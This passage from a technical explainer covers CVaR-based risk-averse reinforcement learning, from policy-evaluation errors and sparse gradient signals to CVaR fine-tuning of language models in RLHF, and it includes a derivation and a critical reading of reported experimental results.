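Godbout and Durand trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. In the two-action counterexample, the programme's policy takes the safe action in state 1 when the risk level is below 0.6 and the risky one when it is above. The true worst case for the safe action puts all the weight on state 1, which raises the risk level there to 1. At that level the policy takes the risky action, so the programme never evaluates the safe action in its worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the programme's value for a policy is always at least the policy's true CVaR, with equality exactly when some worst-case reweighting of the episodes is consistent with risk levels at which the policy would have taken the same actions.

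A policy that ignores the risk level satisfies this condition automatically, which is why evaluation works for fixed policies. To catch the error in practice, a user can simulate the policy the programme returns and compute the CVaR of the simulated returns. If that CVaR falls well short of the programme's figure, the figure is wrong. A match shows only that the figure is accurate for that policy.

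A better algorithm would not make it possible to solve for every α at once. In the three-action problem of Hau and colleagues, the best action in state 1 is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Godbout and Durand calculated that the risk level on arrival in state 1 is 0.5 under all three of the best policies. To be optimal for all three starting levels, a policy that knows only the state and the current risk level would therefore have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest, as the running-total method does.

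Their result leaves open a policy that also remembers the α it started with, because it could tell the three cases apart.

### Learning from the worst episodes

Large problems have too many states to list, so learners usually improve a policy by gradient steps. A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes and makes the actions in episodes with high returns more likely. The simplest version for CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of the batch, like the mini-batch method described earlier. At α = 0.05, the learner must run 100 episodes to get five it can use, and each discarded episode may be a long simulation or a drive with a real robot.

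A low α can also leave the policy with no signal for improvement. If an episode returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, CVaR is flat over a range of success rates, as it is for classification errors. At α = 0.05, it stays at 0 until the policy succeeds in more than 95 per cent of episodes, so raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent does not change the objective. In a typical batch, the worst 5 per cent of episodes are all failures with the same return, so they provide no information about what successful episodes did differently.

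The average return rises with every extra success. A learner can therefore train at α = 1 first and lower α once most episodes succeed, or blend the average return into the objective, as described earlier. Neither change creates more tail episodes, so estimates at a small α remain noisy.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, normally the model before this stage. For a prompt x and response y, the penalised reward is

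G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where r is the reward, π is the language model, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of G. Many harmless responses can then make up for a few very harmful ones.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a CVaR policy gradient for this step. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the method as ranking the sampled responses by reward and updating on the lowest. The objective is the CVaR of G for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The adversary can therefore make bad responses to a prompt more common, but it can't change the mix of prompts, so a prompt to which the model always responds badly gets no extra weight.

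After the prompt, the only randomness comes from the model's sampling, and the model conditions on every token it has generated, so it needs no separate running total.

#### The exact solution does not depend on α

This setting has a consequence that limits what CVaR can do. With no restriction on the model, the average of G is highest when

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}/C(x)

where C(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the definition gives G(x, y) = β ln C(x) for every response. The penalty exactly cancels the differences in reward. A quantity that is the same for every response has a CVaR equal to its average, whatever α is. No other model can have a higher CVaR, since CVaR never exceeds the average and every other model has a lower average. The exact solution of ordinary RLHF is therefore also the exact solution of the CVaR version at every α.

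For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. The solution gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and G is 0.62 for both. The worse response appears 27 per cent of the time, however small α is.

α would affect the result if the objective were the CVaR of the reward alone minus the average penalty. In this example, the worse response would then have a probability of 0.12 at α = 0.5. With G as the objective, α can affect the result only if the network can't represent the exact solution or training stops before reaching it.

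#### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues wanted one model whose caution a user can adjust after training. They give the model α as an input, and a small network turns α into mixing weights for five sets of adjustments to the attention layers. This adds about 1 per cent to the parameter count and 8 per cent to the training time. The α that the model receives stays at the value the user chose instead of changing from step to step, so the impossibility result of Godbout and Durand doesn't apply.

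A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α, and both networks learn together by a version of threshold descent. Each response gets the score

η − (1/α)(η − G)₊

so all responses with G above η have the same score, however good they are.

Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table gives the average score (higher is better) over the worst fraction α of responses on two tasks, avoiding harmful answers and avoiding toxic text. The fixed models use the earlier method, which ranks responses.

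| Model | Harm, α = 0.2 | Harm, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| α stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 | −0.390 | −0.280 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Separate model for each tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
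| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The adjustable model scored within 0.04 points of separately trained models on the harm task, where results varied by about 0.2 between runs. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the separate models better in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons on this task. Training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 had a much larger effect, raising the average harm-task score of the worst fifth of responses by 2.9 points and cutting their average toxicity by almost two thirds.

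Whether training at a low α reduces average reward is harder to establish, because the main comparison includes neither plain average scores nor a model trained by ordinary RLHF. The nearest substitute is the score at α = 0.8, which leaves out only the best fifth of responses. By that measure, the model trained at α = 0.1 did slightly better than the one trained at 0.9 on both tasks, so there was no visible loss from training at the lower α. If training had reached two different exact solutions, the model trained at 0.9 should have scored higher at 0.8. The result fits the argument that α affects how training proceeds and not where it should end, although the tests scored responses without the penalty.

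A drawback of training at a low α appears only on the third task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The score is a classifier's probability of positive sentiment. At α = 0.8, the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 and the one trained at 0.9 scored 0.89, but each figure varied by about 0.25 between runs. The 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with the same model's score of 0.29 at α = 0.2. If the worst fifth of responses average 0.29 and no response can score above 1, the worst four fifths can average at most (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0.82.

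Liu and colleagues report comparable results for the adjustable model with Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times as large as the model in the table, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than 100 times as large.
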